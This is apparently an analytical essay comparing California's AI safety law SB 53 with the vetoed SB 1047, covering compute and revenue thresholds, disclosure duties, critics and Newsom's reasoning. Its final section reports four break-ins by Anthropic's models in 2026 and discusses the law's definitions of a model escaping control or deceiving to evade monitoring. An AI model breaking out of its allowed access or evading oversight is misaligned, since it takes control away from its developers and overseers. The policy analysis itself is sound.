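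They concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" and might work best as "an initial filter" for finding models to examine more closely. Different kinds of models need very different amounts of compute, training keeps getting more efficient, and newer models do more of their computing while answering questions. Training compute also doesn't indicate how people will use a model. SB 1047 had added the $100 million condition to its compute threshold, but that condition was another measure of training cost and had most of the same weaknesses.

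Bommasani and colleagues were also wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, which they called "generally undesirable" as things stood. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built influential and potentially risky models. Their argument is similar to Newsom's first objection but doesn't quite support it, because he had warned about small, specialized models, and a small company can build a powerful general-purpose one.

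The working group gave less support to Newsom's second objection, that SB 1047 regulated models and ignored their uses. The group concentrated on frontier models rather than particular uses of AI because, Bommasani and colleagues explained, that was how it had understood the governor's request. When commenters asked for rules on specific uses, the group listed their suggestions under topics outside its scope. If this objection was Newsom's main reason for the veto, the study he commissioned was an odd way to address it.

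The main recommendation was transparency. An index had given major developers average scores of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about safety, security and testing, and they recommended whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. They called the approach "trust but verify", meaning that developers would supply the information and outsiders would check it.

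These recommendations mirror SB 1047's disclosure rules, but the working group's eight principles include neither the bill's proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models nor its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* is therefore only partly right when it describes the recommendations as mostly mirroring the policies Newsom had vetoed, apart from liability.

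### What the new law requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

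SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own standards, but as the Carnegie Endowment notes, it must then follow what it has written, and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

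With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who manage these risks for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

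SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The $1 billion threshold is twice the one in SB 1047.

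Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to opponents by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final Senate vote, on 13 September, as 29 to 8.

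| Objection | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only large models | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| It ignores uses | Same duties whatever customers did with the model | Same approach, but developers must state each model's intended uses |
| It has no empirical basis | Passed before the state had commissioned a study | Cites the working group's report and requires yearly state reports |
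| It makes developers liable for harm | Attorney General could sue for failing to take reasonable care, including over modified copies | No new liability for harm; fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| It burdens small firms | Exempted cheaper models, but a small firm with a covered model had full duties | A small frontier developer has a few basic duties and faces no fines |

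The two companies in the earlier example show how little the law's coverage changed. The startup that spent $5 million on a biology model still has no duties. The company that spent $120 million on a customer-service model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, does have duties, even if customers use the model only to ask about parcels. If its revenue is $40 million, it must report critical incidents and publish a short description of the model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would not be fined for failing to do either, because the law's civil fines apply only to large frontier developers. If its revenue were $600 million, it would need a full framework and could be fined.

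SB 53 also treats modified copies differently. A startup that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model probably has no duties under the law. The law counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward a model's computing power, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using the threshold amount themselves. The original developer must publish its reports and follow its framework, but the law does not forbid it to release the weights because of what someone else might do with them.

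Newsom (2025) gave his reasons for signing in a letter to the Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*. He called the working group's report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and said the law built on it. He pointed to the lack of national safety standards and asked the legislature to align the law with any that Congress adopted, while keeping California's protections at least as high. He did not mention SB 1047, small models or high-risk uses.

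### How the critics received it

Ball, who had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser, was much calmer about SB 53 than he had been about SB 1047. He told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident Newsom would sign it by the end of September. He doubted the bill would ease most people's worries about AI, such as losing their jobs or what chatbots might say to teenagers. He also did not expect mandatory disclosures about biological risks to make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more. But he added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

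Ball's faint praise is consistent with his position the day after the 2024 veto, when he suggested that both sides might agree on audits, whistleblower protection or some kind of transparency rule. SB 53 includes whistleblower protection and transparency rules, but legislators removed the audits, so the final law required less of developers than Ball had been willing to discuss.

Narayanan had a small part in the process as one of the experts who reviewed the working group's draft. So did Bengio and Brundage, who had taken a different view of SB 1047. Narayanan had also written a paper on evidence-based AI policy with all three of the group's leaders, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it. Reviewing a draft doesn't mean endorsing it, let alone a law that came later.

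One of his ideas did reach the legislature, however. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to base their decisions on marginal risk, citing the paper that Kapoor led and Narayanan co-wrote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then quoted this advice when explaining how SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk. This route from a newsletter critic to California law is better documented than any found for the veto. The advice changed little in practice, because SB 1047 already had a marginal-risk test.

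*California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, a news report from Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, describes SB 53 as one of four AI transparency bills that California passed in under a month, in the absence of national laws specifically regulating AI. Ng's own opinion of SB 53 may be less neutral than the report.

Free-market groups disagreed about SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but warns that the state will have to keep the definition of "frontier" up to date. The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* praises the 2024 veto and calls SB 53 "scaled-back but still problematic", arguing that it lets state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe. SB 53 does not give agencies that power. They receive reports and recommend changes, and the Attorney General can sue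 a large developer that breaks the rules, but models don't need state approval.

### What industry still objected to

Companies and trade groups objected less loudly in 2025 than in 2024, when, Transformer reported, they had warned about liability and, misleadingly, about jail. In 2025 it reported that they raised paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's office. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision that lets companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

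Some objections from 2024 returned in a weaker form. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the law to make clear that a developer had no obligations for models that unconnected parties had substantially modified, a milder version of the 2024 complaint about open-weight models. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, though that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

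Their first complaint was the closest to Newsom's veto message. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, they argued that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They named DeepSeek as a small company with a potentially dangerous model and quoted Newsom's own working group in support. They wrote that excluding such companies failed to address "the very real risks" of their models.

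CalChamber was not entirely consistent. In 2024 it complained that SB 1047 was not limited to large developers, and in 2025 it objected that SB 53 mostly was. Legislators received the argument about small developers in writing, with the support of experts Newsom had chosen. They still kept the revenue threshold, and Newsom signed the bill.

### Which objections he was willing to set aside

Size is the clearest case. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue threshold that exempts even more developers from its main duties. In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom had given the omission of smaller models as a reason for his 2024 veto, but in 2025 he accepted leaving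 that problem for later.

His worry about public confidence had also faded. In 2024 he feared that a law covering only the largest models would make people feel safer than they were, but in 2025 he wrote that such a law would give Californians "greater confidence" that companies were developing frontier AI responsibly. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the law "builds public trust". He could have argued that a disclosure law misleads people less because it promises less, but he didn't, and a published safety framework might well reassure people who never read it.

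None of this proves that Newsom was insincere about size. He may have disliked the same flaw in both bills and decided that only SB 53 had enough advantages to outweigh it. SB 53 also partly addresses the flaw by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department can propose using something other than computing power, such as a model's abilities, but only the legislature can make the change. We can therefore infer only that the exclusion of small models was not enough for a veto in 2025 and probably was not enough in 2024 either.

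SB 53 also doesn't distinguish between uses of AI. Transformer suggested that the law answers an old criticism by targeting companies instead of models, but a company's duties still begin when it trains a large enough model, whether for hospitals or video games. Newsom addressed uses in separate bills, as he had the year before. That autumn, he signed a law on children's access to chatbots and vetoed a broader bill that he thought might end up banning chatbots for minors altogether.

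Newsom had not mentioned liability in 2024, yet its removal was among the biggest changes between the two bills. Wiener's office emphasized that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". One would expect this if liability, or the companies' fear of it, had been an important unstated reason for the veto. But SB 53 also dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the new state board, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered to him. Liability has not disappeared entirely, either. Transformer pointed out that a judge in a later lawsuit could use companies' published frameworks to work out what reasonable care looks like.

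Newsom pointed to the report to explain his decision to sign. He had demanded evidence, and a year later he had a study that the legislature cited in the law. The report also influenced the law's wording, as one of the findings in SB 53 repeats a 24-word sentence from Bommasani and colleagues almost exactly. Of the three objections in his veto message, only the lack of an empirical basis led to any visible work by the state, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than the other two.

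The report explains less of Newsom's change between the two bills than it seems to. The working group recommended transparency largely because so much was still unknown. Even more was unknown in September 2024, so the same reasoning would have supported the disclosure rules in SB 1047. SB 53 also departs from the report on points that mattered to industry. Its main duties depend on a developer's revenue. The working group had warned against customary measures of a company's size, though it allowed that an exemption for small businesses might make sense if the aim was to help startups. The law also doesn't require independent audits, although the working group had stressed outside verification.

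A simpler explanation is that Newsom signed SB 53 because its duties were lighter. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that its requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and contrasted them with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Lawfare agreed that a few developers already followed such practices, but noted that the law also compels those that don't. A law like this is useful mainly for preventing companies from becoming more secretive, and it costs them much less to comply with than one that lets the state sue over a disaster. Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce about a chilling effect fit this explanation well.

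National politics had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had praised federal work on AI safety. By the time he signed SB 53, the Biden administration's executive order on AI was no longer in force, and Senator Ted Cruz had narrowly failed to attach a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a federal budget bill, according to the Center for AI Safety. Newsom's office presented SB 53 as filling a gap left by the federal government. But Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 either, and Newsom had written then that a California-only approach might be justified. The change in Washington made signing more attractive, but it was not evidence that his earlier objections had been met.

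Wiener, who had complained in 2024 that the governor's office did not engage with his own, thanked Newsom in 2025 for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom therefore had a chance to ask for rules on small models or risky uses. There is no public record of his private requests, but legislators' amendments moved the bill in the opposite direction, and he signed it.

### The first year in force

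SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is still little official reporting on it. The state's first summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due at the beginning of 2027, as are the Department of Technology's first recommendations. The summaries will be anonymous and will combine the reports, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies were involved.

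The four break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53. They injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion of damage and, as far as the company could find, involved no attempt at concealment. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must report deception only if a model used it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore probably had no duty to report the break-ins as critical safety incidents.

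SB 1047 might have covered near misses, because its broader definition of a safety incident did not require anyone to be hurt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident in SB 53 to those that result in harm. There was a case for this, since Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones. But they had also recommended revising the definition as reports came in, and California will find it harder to know what to revise if it receives no reports of near misses.

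The law's rules on internal use have held up better, because they require a company's framework to address the risk that a model will get around human oversight, even before anyone outside the company has used the model. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the emergency shutdown mechanism that Newsom was considering by September 2026.
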